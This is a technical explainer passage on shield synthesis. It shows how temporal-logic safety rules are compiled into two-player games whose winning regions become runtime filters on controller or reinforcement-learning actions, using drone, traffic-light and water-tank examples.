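# Shielding with two-player games: how temporal-logic safety rules become runtime filters on a controller's actions

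## What is a shield, and what problem does it solve?

In computer science and control engineering, a shield is a small component that runs beside a controller and blocks or replaces actions that could lead to violating a stated safety rule, while leaving other actions unchanged. The controller may be a hardware design, a hand-written program or a policy learned by trial and error. Before the controller runs, an engineer writes the rule in a formal logic, and an algorithm computes the shield from that rule and a simplified model of the controller's environment.

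*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) explains shielding with the example of a delivery drone. The airspace is a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings, and the drone moves one cell north, east, south or west at each step. If it flies north from cell 4A, it reaches 4B with probability $p$, but with probability $1-p$ a southwest wind carries it diagonally into 5B, which contains a building. A learned policy chooses the moves, and the safety rule is that the drone must never hit a building. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe moves to choose from at each step. A post-shield lets the policy choose first and replaces an unsafe move with a safe one before the drone carries it out.

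The shield has to act before a violation becomes unavoidable. In the corner of the grid that Könighofer and colleagues work through, the drone flies only north or east. Once it reaches 4A, it is too late, because either move can end in 5B. The shield must therefore keep the drone out of 4A, before anything has gone wrong. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. An algorithm finds such points of no return by solving a two-player game that treats the wind as an opponent.

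### Why training alone gives no guarantee

The windy grid is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning. An MDP has a set of states (here the cells), an initial state and a set of actions. A transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function attaches a number to every transition. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The learning algorithm, or agent, starts without knowing the probabilities. It acts, observes the next state and the reward $r_t$, and adjusts its policy so as to raise the expected value of the return

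$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much later rewards count.

Learning of this kind needs exploration, which means trying actions whose consequences the agent has not seen. An unprotected drone exploring real airspace would learn to avoid buildings by crashing into them. Engineers can penalize collisions, but the penalty applies only after a collision has happened, and it does not guarantee that the finished policy is safe. Suppose the drone loses 1 point per step and 100 per collision, and a narrow gap between two buildings saves 4 steps at a 2% risk of collision. Ignoring discounting, the gap saves 4 points and loses an expected 2, so the optimal policy flies through it. A large enough penalty would make the optimal policy avoid the gap, but a neural network trained on a finite number of flights may still not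 find that policy.

### Why not prove the whole controller safe?

Formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves things about programs and circuits, has two approaches that predate shields. In model checking, an algorithm examines every possible behaviour of a finished design and either proves that the design meets a specification or produces a counterexample. In reactive synthesis, an algorithm constructs the design from the specification. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), the paper that introduced shields, explains why both often fail in practice.

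Model checking requires analyzing the design in full detail, and the number of states multiplies with every component. For example, a factory cell of ten machines with five states each has about ten million joint states (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, 2018). A company also cannot model-check a component it bought without the source code.

Reactive synthesis needs a complete specification, and Bloem and colleagues point out that writing one can be as hard as building the design. For the logic this field uses, the worst-case running time also grows doubly exponentially with the length of the specification. A complete specification is even harder to write for a learned controller, because engineers often use learning where they cannot write down what good behaviour is. Alshiekh and colleagues mention an autonomous car that should reach its goal quickly,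 drive smoothly and suit its driver's preferences. *Follow the STARs* (2025) adds that engineers who build the specification into the controller must repeat the synthesis whenever the objective, the environment or the reward changes.

A shield escapes much of this because it enforces only a few critical rules and needs no knowledge of the controller's insides. Bloem and colleagues use a traffic light where a highway crosses a farm road. The real controller may coordinate with other crossings, read car sensors and pedestrian buttons, and take account of the weather. Three rules matter for safety:

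- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- When an emergency vehicle approaches, both roads have red.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both.

These rules mention three signals, the emergency input and the two lights, so a shield for them can stay small however complicated the controller is. The shield works for any controller with the same signals, and a certifying authority can examine it alone. The model of the surroundings can stay small too, since the drone's shield can ignore the temperature and the delivery address. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods handle environments with billions of states, but that real applications may require far more.

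The shield enforces only the rules that someone wrote down, and it guarantees them only within the model it was built from. If a building is missing from the map, the shield will not stop the drone from flying into it.

### Reactive systems, traces and temporal logic

The traffic-light controller is a reactive system, which means it reads an input and gives an output at every time step, without end. The usual formal model of such a system is a Mealy machine. It has a finite set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, a transition function $\delta$ that maps a state and an input to the next state, and an output function $\lambda$ that maps a state and an input to an output.

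For example, a simple traffic light cycles through four states: highway, pause, farm road, pause. Its input $p$ is 1 when an emergency vehicle approaches and 0 otherwise. On input 0, it shows green to the road whose turn it is, or red to both during a pause, and moves to the next state. On input 1, it shows red to both roads and stays in the same state. Each output lists the highway's light first and the farm road's second, with g for green and r for red. Starting in the highway state, the inputs 0, 0, 1, 0 produce the outputs gr, rr, rr, rg. The infinite sequence of input-output pairs that begins (0, gr), (0, rr), (1, rr), (0, rg) is a trace. A specification is a set of allowed traces, and a system satisfies it if the set contains every trace the system can produce.

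Engineers use formulas to describe infinite sets of infinite sequences, since nobody can list them all. Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for verifying programs, adds operators for time to ordinary Boolean logic.

| Formula | Reading | It holds at step $i$ if |
|---|---|---|
| $X\,a$ | next | $a$ holds at step $i+1$ |
| $G\,a$ | always | $a$ holds at step $i$ and at every later step |
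| $F\,a$ | eventually | $a$ holds at step $i$ or at some later step |
| $a\,U\,b$ | until | $b$ holds at some step $j \ge i$, and $a$ holds at every step from $i$ up to but not including $j$ |

A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at its first step. Alshiekh and colleagues use the example $G(r \lor X g)$, where $r$ and $g$ are arbitrary propositions. The formula means that at every step, either $r$ holds now or $g$ holds one step later, so if $r$ fails at step 7, $g$ must hold at step 8.

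For the traffic light, let $h$ mean that the highway has green and $f$ that the farm road has green. The three rules become

$$G\,\neg(h \land f), \qquad G\,(p \to \neg h \land \neg f), \qquad G\,(h \to X\neg f) \land G\,(f \to X\neg h).$$

The last formula forbids a green light for the farm road in the step right after the highway had one, and vice versa. Since the first formula forbids green for both at once, both lights must be red for at least one step before green switches from one road to the other.

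All three are safety specifications, which means that any trace that violates one does so after finitely many steps, and no continuation can undo the violation. Some safety specifications apply to each moment separately, such as the rule that the level in a water tank must never fall below one litre. Others depend on what happened earlier, such as the rule that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds.

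"The drone eventually delivers its package", or $F\,\textit{delivered}$, is by contrast a liveness property. No finite flight violates it, because the drone may still deliver the package later. Adding a deadline turns it into a safety property, because a drone that must deliver within 30 minutes has failed for good once that time has passed. Many requirements combine safety and liveness. The formula $\textit{carrying}\;U\;\textit{delivered}$ is violated at a definite moment if the drone drops the package on the way. It is also violated if the drone circles forever with the package, but then there is no particular moment at which the violation occurs. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, cite a theorem of Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider that every property splits into a safety part and a liveness part. The first shields enforced safety properties, for which there is always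 a last moment when an intervention can still prevent a violation.

### From halting programs to correcting actions

Reactive synthesis goes back to a question that the logician Alonzo Church posed at a summer institute at Cornell in 1957. He asked for a method that takes a requirement in a formal logic and either finds a circuit that meets it or determines that no such circuit exists (quoted in Thomas, 2008, *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games*). Büchi and Landweber gave the first game-based solution in 1969. Their method, like Church's question, concerned the whole circuit.

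Control engineers came closer to the shield in the 1980s. Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham modelled a plant, such as a factory machine, as a source of events like starting a job, finishing it or breaking down. Some events are controllable, meaning that an outside agent can prevent them. A start is controllable and a breakdown is not. Their supervisor observes the events so far and disables controllable ones so that the plant never leaves its legal behaviour. Disabling every controllable event would often achieve this, so they looked for a supervisor that disables as little as possible. In 1987, in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, they reduced the question of whether a supervisor exists to finding the largest controllable set of event sequences within the legal ones. A pre-shield acts much like this supervisor, with the learning agent replacing the controllable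 part of the plant.

In a separate line of work in computer security, Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) analysed monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when the next step would break a policy. One example policy forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. Its monitor needs two states, one for before the first read and one for after, and halts the program if it tries to send in the second state. Schneider proved that monitors of this type can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, they cannot enforce a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds, because halting the program does not stop time from passing.

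Ligatti and colleagues gave the monitor more powers. Their suppression automata can drop individual actions, their insertion automata can add actions, and their edit automata can do both. Yliès Falcone and colleagues proposed a monitor that holds actions in a buffer and releases them once the execution has proved safe.

None of these tools suits a traffic light or a drone. A halted traffic controller still leaves cars at the crossing, and a drone in the air keeps moving even without a command. The system receives a new input at every step and must produce an output each time, so an enforcer cannot drop a step, add one or wait for more information. Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues (2016) call this requirement instantaneity in *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers*. They write it as $|\sigma| = |E(\sigma)|$, meaning that after receiving any sequence $\sigma$ of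 events, the enforcer $E$ has released a sequence of the same length. The enforcer can only change the content of the current step. Theirs may edit the program's inputs as well as its outputs, whereas the shield of Bloem and colleagues corrects only outputs.

Unlike Schneider's monitor, a shield cannot halt the system. For most of the policies that interested Schneider, stopping is always possible and safe, so his monitor can wait until the forbidden step is about to happen. When a shield substitutes an output, it must leave the system in a state from which it can keep choosing safe outputs at every later step, whatever inputs arrive. Shield synthesis therefore requires solving a game, whereas an automaton that tracks past steps is enough for a halting monitor.

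Bloem and colleagues require two properties of a shield. *Correctness* means that the controller and the shield together satisfy the critical rules, even when the controller alone would break them. *Minimum interference* means that the shield changes an output only when it must, and then as little as possible. Ligatti and colleagues had earlier proposed similar requirements, called soundness and transparency. Correctness alone is easy to achieve. A shield that shows red to both roads forever satisfies all three traffic rules, but no car ever crosses. Only minimum interference protects the useful things the controller does that the rules don't require. "As little as possible" needs a careful definition, since a small correction now can force larger ones later.

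Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in 2017, and their paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2018. Around the same time, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related method for continuous systems, using a theorem prover instead of a game solver. Bloem and colleagues had in mind hardware that its makers believed to be correct, so the shield would rarely have to act. A learning agent, however, routinely picks unsafe actions early in training. Its shield may have to intervene often, and each intervention changes the experience from which the agent learns.

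## How does a temporal-logic rule become a two-player game?

Alshiekh and colleagues build the game from two finite automata. One reads the system's run and tracks whether it has broken the safety rule, and the other tracks what the environment can do. Each pair of states, one from each automaton, is a position in a game between the controller and its environment. The controller wins if it never breaks the rule. Their running example is a hot-water tank.

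The tank holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, a closed valve lets in nothing, and between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy consumption depends on the water level in a way that nobody knows beforehand. A learning agent therefore sets the valve once per second and tries to find out how to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, which limits wear. In LTL, the rule has four parts:

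$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\textit{level} > 0) \;\land\; G(\textit{level} < 100) \\
\land\;& G\big((\textit{open} \land X\,\textit{close}) \to XX\,\textit{close} \land XXX\,\textit{close}\big) \\
\land\;& G\big((\textit{close} \land X\,\textit{open}) \to XX\,\textit{open} \land XXX\,\textit{open}\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Under the third part, if the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for two more steps, three in total. The fourth part is the same rule with open and closed swapped. The formula does not include energy use, because the agent is responsible for saving energy.

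### Bad prefixes

The formula describes infinite traces, but at any moment a shield has seen only finitely many steps. Kupferman and Vardi (2001), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, connect the two through bad prefixes, which are finite sequences that no continuation can turn into an allowed trace. For the tank, the valve settings open, close, open form a bad prefix regardless of the water level, because the valve stayed closed for only one second.

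Every violation of a safety formula begins with a bad prefix. Many safety formulas are easy to recognize. A formula is always a safety formula if its only temporal operators are $G$ and $X$ once it is written so that negations apply only to single propositions. The tank's formula meets this condition. Deciding whether an arbitrary LTL formula is a safety formula is PSPACE-complete, so the known algorithms can take exponential time.

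A prefix can be bad before the violation is visible. In Kupferman and Vardi's example, $G(p \lor (Xq \land X\neg q))$, if $p$ fails now, then $q$ must be both true and false at the next step. That is impossible, so the prefix is already bad, and an automaton that waited for the next step would detect the violation too late.

The formula alone determines whether a prefix is bad. But it doesn't describe how cars move, so finding situations like that of the car that can no longer brake before the cliff requires a model of the environment.

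### The safety automaton

A safety automaton is a tuple $(Q, q_0, \Sigma, \delta_s, F)$ with a finite set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, an alphabet $\Sigma$, a transition function $\delta_s$, and a set $F \subseteq Q$ of safe states. At each step it reads a letter consisting of an observation $l$ and an action $a$. A trace satisfies the rule if the automaton stays in $F$ forever.

Each state effectively records what the rule still requires. The earlier formula $G(r \lor Xg)$ needs only two safe states. In one, nothing is outstanding, and in the other, $g$ must hold at the current step. If $r$ fails, the automaton moves to the state where $g$ is due. If $g$ fails when it is due, the automaton moves to an error state and stays there.

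Engineers usually generate the automaton from the formula by program, as *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) points out. The construction of Kupferman and Vardi has two stages:

1. A standard translation turns the formula into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton. Such an automaton reads infinite sequences and may have several possible next states for the same letter. It accepts a sequence if at least one of its possible runs visits accepting states infinitely often.
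2. A subset construction makes the automaton deterministic. The new automaton keeps track of the whole set of states that the Büchi automaton could be in. If none of the states in the set can accept any continuation, the sequence so far is a bad prefix.

Model checking can often skip the second stage. Kupferman and Vardi show that for most natural safety formulas, a nondeterministic automaton about as large as the Büchi automaton detects at least one bad prefix of every violating trace. A game cannot use this shortcut directly, because the two players' moves must determine a single next state.

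For the tank, the deterministic automaton has six safe states and an error state. The safe states record the valve's setting and how long it has been in place:

| State | Valve so far | Next state if open | Next state if closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $q_a$ | closed, free to switch | $q_b$ | $q_a$ |
| $q_b$ | open for 1 second | $q_c$ | error |
| $q_c$ | open for 2 seconds | $q_d$ | error |
| $q_d$ | open, free to switch | $q_d$ | $q_e$ |
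| $q_e$ | closed for 1 second | error | $q_f$ |
| $q_f$ | closed for 2 seconds | error | $q_a$ |

These transitions apply while the level is between 1 and 99 litres. Any other level leads to the error state, so the automaton is slightly stricter than the formula, which would allow a level of half a litre. Alshiekh and colleagues sort the levels into only three groups (below 1, from 1 to 99, and above 99) because the rule doesn't depend on finer differences.

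### A finite model of the environment

The safety automaton can recognize an overflow, but it does not encode how fast the tank fills. The abstraction, a second automaton $(Q_M, q_{0,M}, \Sigma, \delta_M, F_M)$ over the same alphabet, provides that information. A function $f$ maps each state of the MDP to an observation, such as the water level rounded down to a whole litre. The second automaton is an abstraction of the MDP if every trace the MDP can produce keeps the automaton inside $F_M$.

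The abstraction must allow everything the real environment can do, and it may allow more. It contains no probabilities, so a wind that blows on every second flight and one that blows once in a million flights lead to the same abstraction if both can push the drone into the same cells.

For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues divide the level into 100 cells, where cell $k$ contains the levels from $k$ up to but not including $k+1$. With the valve open, the inflow of 1 to 2 litres per second minus the outflow of 0 to 1 litres per second raises the level by 0 to 2 litres each second, so water that starts in cell 50 ends in cell 50, 51 or 52. With the valve closed, the level falls by at most 1 litre, so it ends in cell 49 or 50. The model needs no information about the heater, and it has finitely many states although the real level can take infinitely many values.

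An abstraction can also be too permissive to be useful. An automaton with one safe state that accepts every sequence is a valid abstraction of any environment, but for the tank it would allow the water to drop from 50 litres to nothing within a second, which no controller could prevent. The abstraction has to rule out enough impossible behaviour that a controller can satisfy the safety rule, without ruling out anything that can really happen. Dividing a continuous quantity into cells also loses information, which matters more for fast vehicles than for a slow tank.

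Later work keeps this basic structure. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still builds the shield from a finite abstraction and an automaton that recognizes bad prefixes, although the rule only has to hold with a required probability.

### The game

Alshiekh and colleagues combine the two automata into a safety game

$$\mathcal{G} = (G, g_0, \Sigma_I, \Sigma_O, \delta, F^g).$$

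Here $G$ is the set of game states (not the temporal operator), $g_0$ is the initial state, $\Sigma_I$ contains the environment's moves and $\Sigma_O$ the system's moves. The function $\delta$ gives the next state, and $F^g$ is the set of safe game states. The components come from the two automata as follows, with $L$ for the set of observations and $A$ for the set of actions:

$$
\begin{aligned}
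G &= Q \times Q_M, \qquad g_0 = (q_0, q_{0,M}), \qquad \Sigma_I = L, \qquad \Sigma_O = A, \\
\delta\big((q, q_M), l, a\big) &= \big(\delta_s(q, (l,a)),\; \delta_M(q_M, (l,a))\big), \\
F^g &= (F \times Q_M) \,\cup\, \big(Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)\big).
\end{aligned}
$$

A game state is a pair of states, one from each automaton. Both automata read the same observation and action and move at the same time.

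In this definition, the environment moves first at each step by picking an observation. The system responds with an action, and the two moves determine the next game state. A strategy for the system is a function $\rho: G \times \Sigma_I \to \Sigma_O$ that takes the current game state and the environment's latest move and returns an action. It needs no record of earlier moves, because the pair of automaton states contains everything about the past that matters for safety. A strategy is winning if every infinite play that follows it stays in $F^g$, whatever the environment does.

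The order of moves can decide whether a rule is enforceable. Pnueli (2006), in *Synthesis of Designs*, gives two reasons why a specification may be impossible for any system to satisfy. It may be contradictory, like $g \land \neg g$, or it may require clairvoyance. Suppose $r$ is a request from the environment and $g$ is a grant from the system. A system that sees the request before it moves can satisfy $G(g \leftrightarrow r)$. It cannot satisfy $G(g \leftrightarrow X r)$, because it would have to know now whether a request will arrive at the next step.

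### When the environment breaks the model

The first part of $F^g$ contains the game states in which the rule has not been broken. The second part contains every game state in which the abstraction has left its safe states $F_M$, even if the rule has also been broken. The abstraction leaves $F_M$ only when the environment does something that the model excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues count all states in the second part as won by the system and merge them into a single "paradise state".

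States reached after the environment violates the abstraction count as wins for the system. If they counted as losses, the environment could win by making a move the abstraction excludes. In the tank game, it could let 50 litres vanish in one second, so the system would lose from every state, the winning region would be empty, and no shield would exist. With these states counted as wins, a shielded controller can break the rule only after the environment has violated the abstraction.

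Suppose a leak drains 3 litres per second from the real tank. With the valve closed, the level drops from cell 50 to cell 47 in one step, which the abstraction excludes, so the shield moves to the paradise state. Every action is winning there, so the shield never intervenes again, although the leaking tank may need protection more than the intact one did. Entering the paradise state proves that the model is wrong, so an engineer can use it to trigger an alarm.

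### The tank game

The tank example reverses the move order of the formal definition. The system sets the valve first and the environment then chooses the new level, because each transition in the diagrams of Alshiekh and colleagues pairs a valve setting with the level that results from it. If the environment moved first, as in the formal definition, the system could win by choosing a valve setting that is inconsistent with the new level. For example, it could choose "open" after the level fell from cell 3 to cell 2. The abstraction excludes that combination because the level never falls while the valve is open, so the play would move to the paradise state. Keeping the formal order would require an abstraction that also records the previous valve setting.

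In one game state, the level is in cell 50 and the safety automaton is in $q_d$, which means the valve is open and free to switch. If the system leaves the valve open, the environment chooses cell 50, 51 or 52 as the next level, and the automaton stays in $q_d$. If the system closes the valve, the environment chooses cell 49 or 50, and the automaton moves to $q_e$. The valve must then stay closed for two more seconds. If the system opens it at the next step, the play goes to the error state and the system loses.

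The six safe states of the safety automaton and the 100 cells give 600 pairs. Every pair in which the rule is broken and the abstraction is intact becomes part of one error state, and every pair in which the abstraction is broken becomes part of the paradise state. The game therefore has

$$6 \times 100 + 2 = 602$$

states. Without merging, there would be $7 \times 101 = 707$, since each automaton has an error state of its own. Some of the 602 are redundant. For example, no move leads to cell 0 together with a safe automaton state, because a level below 1 litre sends the safety automaton to its error state at once.

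The game must still be solved to find which valve settings are dangerous. At 3 litres with the valve open, for example, closing it breaks no rule at that moment, but the valve must then stay closed while the water may keep draining.

### How large can the automaton become?

For a safety formula of length $n$, Kupferman and Vardi prove that an automaton for all bad prefixes needs at most $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states, and that some formulas require $2^{2^{\Omega(\sqrt{n})}}$. Translating the formula into a Büchi automaton can cause one exponential increase, because the automaton's states correspond to sets of subformulas. The subset construction can cause another, because each new state is a set of the Büchi automaton's states.

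The proof of the lower bound uses a rule that is short to write but takes a lot of memory to monitor. A sequence consists of bits, separators and a special marker. The rule requires the first marker to be followed by an $m$-bit code that has not appeared before. An LTL formula of length proportional to $m^2$ can express this. A deterministic automaton, however, must remember which codes have appeared, since any of them could follow the marker. There are $2^m$ codes, so there are $2^{2^m}$ possible sets of codes. For 5-bit codes, that is $2^{32}$ sets, or about 4.3 billion.

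Reactive synthesis from full LTL, including liveness properties, has the same kind of worst case. The problem, which Pnueli and Rosner studied in *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989), is 2EXPTIME-complete, so doubly exponential time is enough and no algorithm can avoid it on all inputs. Pnueli attributes one exponent to translating the formula into a Büchi automaton and the other to determinizing that automaton. Determinization is also harder with liveness properties than for safety, where the subset construction is enough.

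Shields usually stay far from these limits because typical safety rules need little memory. For the three traffic-light rules, the automaton records only whether the highway, the farm road or neither had green at the previous step. The tank's automaton counts seconds. If the valve had to keep each setting for $k$ seconds instead of three, the automaton would need $2k$ safe states, or 20 for a ten-second minimum. A rule that applies to each moment separately, such as "never enter a cell with a building", needs only one safe state and an error state. As Alshiekh and colleagues observe, the shield is then no larger than the abstraction, apart from the error and paradise states. Their algorithm takes the automaton as its input, so an engineer who finds it easier to draw the automaton than to write the formula can skip the translation.

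On a computer with 16 GB of memory, synthesizing the tank's shield took less than a second. A shield that kept a simulated car away from walls took 2 seconds, and one for a maze game modelled on Pac-Man took less than 7.

The abstraction is more often the bottleneck. As in model checking, every additional quantity in the environment multiplies the number of states. A second, independent tank under the same controller would give $100 \times 100$ combinations of levels and $6 \times 6$ combinations of valve states, or 360,000 pairs instead of 600. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticizes shields computed in advance because analysing every combination of state and action can take huge amounts of time and memory. It proposes computing the shield during operation, and only for states that the agent could reach in the near future. This method looks a fixed number of steps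 ahead, so it suits problems in which short-term planning is enough to avoid many violations.

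## Which states are recoverable, and how are they computed?

Every state of a safety game is unsafe, dangerous or winning. In an unsafe state, the play has already broken the rule. In a dangerous state, the rule still holds, but the environment can force a violation later, whatever the system does. From a winning state, the system can stay safe forever. The winning states, which together form the winning region, are the recoverable states, because a shield that intervenes there can still prevent every violation, whatever the controller has done so far.

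In the drone's grid, the cells with buildings are unsafe and 4A is dangerous. Könighofer and colleagues draw the dangerous cells as nested boxes. The wind can force a crash in one move from the box next to the buildings, which contains 4A, and in two or three moves from the boxes further out. The boxes correspond to the steps of an algorithm that starts at the unsafe states and works backwards. At each step, the algorithm adds the states from which the environment can force the play into the set found so far.

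### Working backwards

For a set $X$ of game states, the controllable predecessor is the set of states from which the system can make sure that the next state is in $X$:

$$\mathrm{CPre}(X) = \{\, g \in G \mid \text{for every } l \in \Sigma_I \text{ there is an } a \in \Sigma_O \text{ with } \delta(g,l,a) \in X \,\}.$$

The order of "for every" and "there is" follows the order of moves. In the tank and drone games, the system moves first, so there must instead be a single action that leads into $X$ for every move of the environment.

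The winning region $W$ satisfies the equation

$$W = F^g \cap \mathrm{CPre}(W),$$

which means that every state in $W$ is safe now and lets the system remain in $W$ for another step. The empty set satisfies the equation as well, since no move leads into it. The winning region is the largest solution, called the greatest fixed point. To find it, the algorithm starts with all safe states and removes those that the system cannot defend:

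```
W := F^g
repeat
    W_old := W
    W := F^g ∩ CPre(W_old)
until W = W_old
return W
```

Let $W_0 = F^g$, and let $W_i$ be the set after round $i$. Enlarging $X$ can only enlarge $\mathrm{CPre}(X)$, so each $W_i$ is contained in $W_{i-1}$. Each round thus removes at least one state or changes nothing, and the algorithm stops when a round changes nothing. Since the game has finitely many states, the algorithm stops after at most $|F^g| + 1$ rounds.

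### Solving the water tank

Suppose the tank's level is a whole number of litres, and levels from 1 to 99 are safe. Each second, the level rises by at most 2 litres with the valve open and falls by at most 1 litre with it closed. Pairing each of the 99 safe levels with each of the safety automaton's six safe states gives 594 game states. For example, the state $(3, q_d)$ means the tank holds 3 litres and the valve is open and free to switch.

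| Round | Removed because the tank may run dry | Removed because the tank may overflow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(1,q_e)$, $(1,q_f)$ | $(98,q_b)$, $(99,q_b)$, $(98,q_c)$, $(99,q_c)$ |
| 2 | $(2,q_e)$ | $(96,q_b)$, $(97,q_b)$ |
| 3 | none | none |

In $q_e$ and $q_f$, the valve closed one or two seconds ago and must stay closed. With 1 litre left, the tank can run dry within the next second, so round 1 removes $(1,q_e)$ and $(1,q_f)$. Round 2 removes $(2,q_e)$ because it can lead to $(1,q_f)$. Near the top of the tank, the valve must stay open in $q_b$ and $q_c$, and the level may rise by 2 litres. Round 3 removes nothing. Nine states are dangerous, and the other 585 are winning.

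The state $(3,q_d)$ is winning, because the system can leave the valve open. Closing it is a mistake, however, since the outflow can then lead to a violation in three seconds:

$$(3,q_d) \xrightarrow{\text{close}} (2,q_e) \xrightarrow{\text{close}} (1,q_f) \xrightarrow{\text{close}} \text{error}.$$

The shield blocks closing in this state because the tank could run dry in the worst case. If nobody draws water, the level stays at 3 litres.

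From 4 litres, the same three seconds lead at worst to $(1,q_a)$, where the valve can open again. Closing is therefore safe at $1 + 3 \times 1 = 4$ litres or more. Opening is safe up to $99 - 3 \times 2 = 93$ litres, because the valve must then stay open for three seconds and the level may rise by 2 litres in each. Alshiekh and colleagues give the same two thresholds. If the level gets too low, their shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the tank holds 4 litres. These numbers follow from the three-second rule and the flow rates, and nobody programmed them into the shield.

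By contrast, a monitor that looks only one step ahead blocks an action only if the next state could be unsafe. At 3 litres it allows the valve to close, since the next level will be 2 or 3. Two seconds later, the play may be in $(1,q_f)$. The monitor then detects the problem too late to guarantee safety, because a closed valve can let the tank run dry and an open one breaks the three-second rule.

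Looking three steps ahead would be enough for the tank, but a car that needs five seconds to brake and makes ten decisions per second would need a monitor that looks about fifty steps ahead. The fixed-point algorithm needs no preset limit. It stops when a round removes no states, because looking further ahead would reveal no new danger.

### The running time

The pseudocode examines every move in the game in every round. If the game graph has $|V|$ vertices and $|E|$ edges, this takes up to $O(|V| \cdot |E|)$ operations. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes the standard way to reduce this to $O(|E|)$.

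The graph has separate vertices for the system's turns and the environment's turns. When the algorithm removes a vertex, it checks only the edges leading into that vertex. If an edge comes from an environment vertex, the algorithm removes that vertex too, because the environment needs only one way to win. For each system vertex, the algorithm keeps a count of the edges leading to remaining vertices. It lowers the count by one for each edge lost and removes the vertex when the count reaches zero. The algorithm handles each edge at most once, so the running time is linear in the size of the graph.

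In the tank game, $(3,q_d)$ starts with a count of 2, one for opening and one for closing. After the algorithm removes $(2,q_e)$, closing is no longer safe and the count drops to 1. The count stays at 1, so the state is winning, and the shield allows only opening in it.

From the environment's side, a safety game is a reachability game, in which a player tries to reach a given set of states. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a textbook on games on graphs, Fijalkow (2026) calls the linear-time algorithm for reachability games the book's most fundamental result.

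### Why no shield can protect a larger set

The algorithm's result $W$ is the winning region. Because $W = F^g \cap \mathrm{CPre}(W)$, every state in $W$ is safe, and from each one the system can answer any observation with a response that leads to a state in $W$. The system can therefore keep the play in $W$ forever, and a shield that does so never runs out of safe actions.

The environment can win from every state outside $W$. Unsafe states have rank 0, and each state that the algorithm removed in round $i$ has rank $i$. A state of rank $i \ge 1$ is not in $\mathrm{CPre}(W_{i-1})$, so the environment has an observation after which every action leads out of $W_{i-1}$, where all states have rank $i-1$ or lower. If the environment chooses such an observation at every step, the rank falls each time, so the play reaches an unsafe state after at most $i$ steps. In the tank, $(2,q_e)$ has rank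 2, and the water can run out two seconds later. The argument is the same when the system moves first, except that the environment picks its move after seeing the action.

Together, the two arguments prove that from every state, one player or the other has a winning strategy. *Games on Graphs* (2024) states this result, called determinacy, for reachability games in general. Not every game is determined. In rock-paper-scissors, where both players move at once, neither has a strategy that is certain to win.

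$W$ is the largest set a shield can protect, because the environment would win from any state outside it. A shield therefore has to block every action that can lead out of $W$. It need not block any other action, because the system can still stay safe afterwards.

The shield has to block actions that could lead outside $W$, even though the wind isn't trying to crash the drone and a state outside $W$ may be harmless in practice. Alshiekh and colleagues show why by constructing a second MDP from the abstraction, in which every move that the abstraction allows has a positive probability. If the shield let through an action that it normally blocks, a violation in this MDP would have a positive probability no matter what the agent did afterwards. The shield has to prevent this because it is computed only from the abstraction, which fits both this MDP and the real environment.

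This makes $W$ the largest set relative to the model. If the real tank never lost more than half a litre per second, closing the valve at 3 litres would be harmless, since at least 1.5 litres would remain after three seconds. A shield built for an outflow of up to 1 litre per second would still block it. A more precise model would make the winning region larger and the shield less restrictive.

### Why the strategy needs no memory

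A strategy that uses the whole history of the play can do no better than one that uses only the current game state and the latest observation. For each state in $W$ and each observation, it is enough to fix one action that keeps the game in $W$. The environment's strategy outside $W$ defeats every response, including those that depend on the whole history.

This works only because the game state includes the state of the safety automaton. Suppose the tank holds 2 litres and the valve is closed. If the valve has been closed for three seconds or more, the game is in $(2,q_a)$ and the system can open the valve. If it closed one second ago, the game is in $(2,q_e)$ and the tank may run dry.

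The shield can therefore store the allowed actions for each game state and observation in a table, or compute them with a fixed circuit. If several actions are safe, any of them preserves the guarantee, so a shield that replaces an action can choose among them by other criteria.

### Games too large to list

Linear time is of little help if the graph is too large to write down. A circuit with 40 latches (one-bit memory elements) has $2^{40}$ possible states, about 1.1 trillion. Brenguier, Pérez and colleagues (2014) note in *AbsSynthe* that solving a safety game takes linear time on an explicit graph but is EXPTIME-complete when a circuit describes the graph.

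Symbolic algorithms represent each set of states as a Boolean formula over the latches instead of listing the states. The formula "latch 1 is on" describes half of the 1.1 trillion states. Programs usually store these formulas as binary decision diagrams (BDDs). A BDD is a graph that tests the bits of a state in a fixed order, follows one edge for 0 and another for 1, and ends at a node that shows whether the state belongs to the set. The program stores identical parts of the graph only once. For a fixed order of the bits, every set has exactly one reduced diagram, which makes it easy to check whether $W$ has changed since the last round.

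The algorithm can also compute each backward step on formulas. Let $x$ stand for the values of the latches now and $x'$ for their values at the next step. Let $u$ be the environment's inputs and $c$ the system's. The formula $T$ is true when the circuit moves from $x$ to $x'$ on these inputs. If $S$ describes a set of lost states, then

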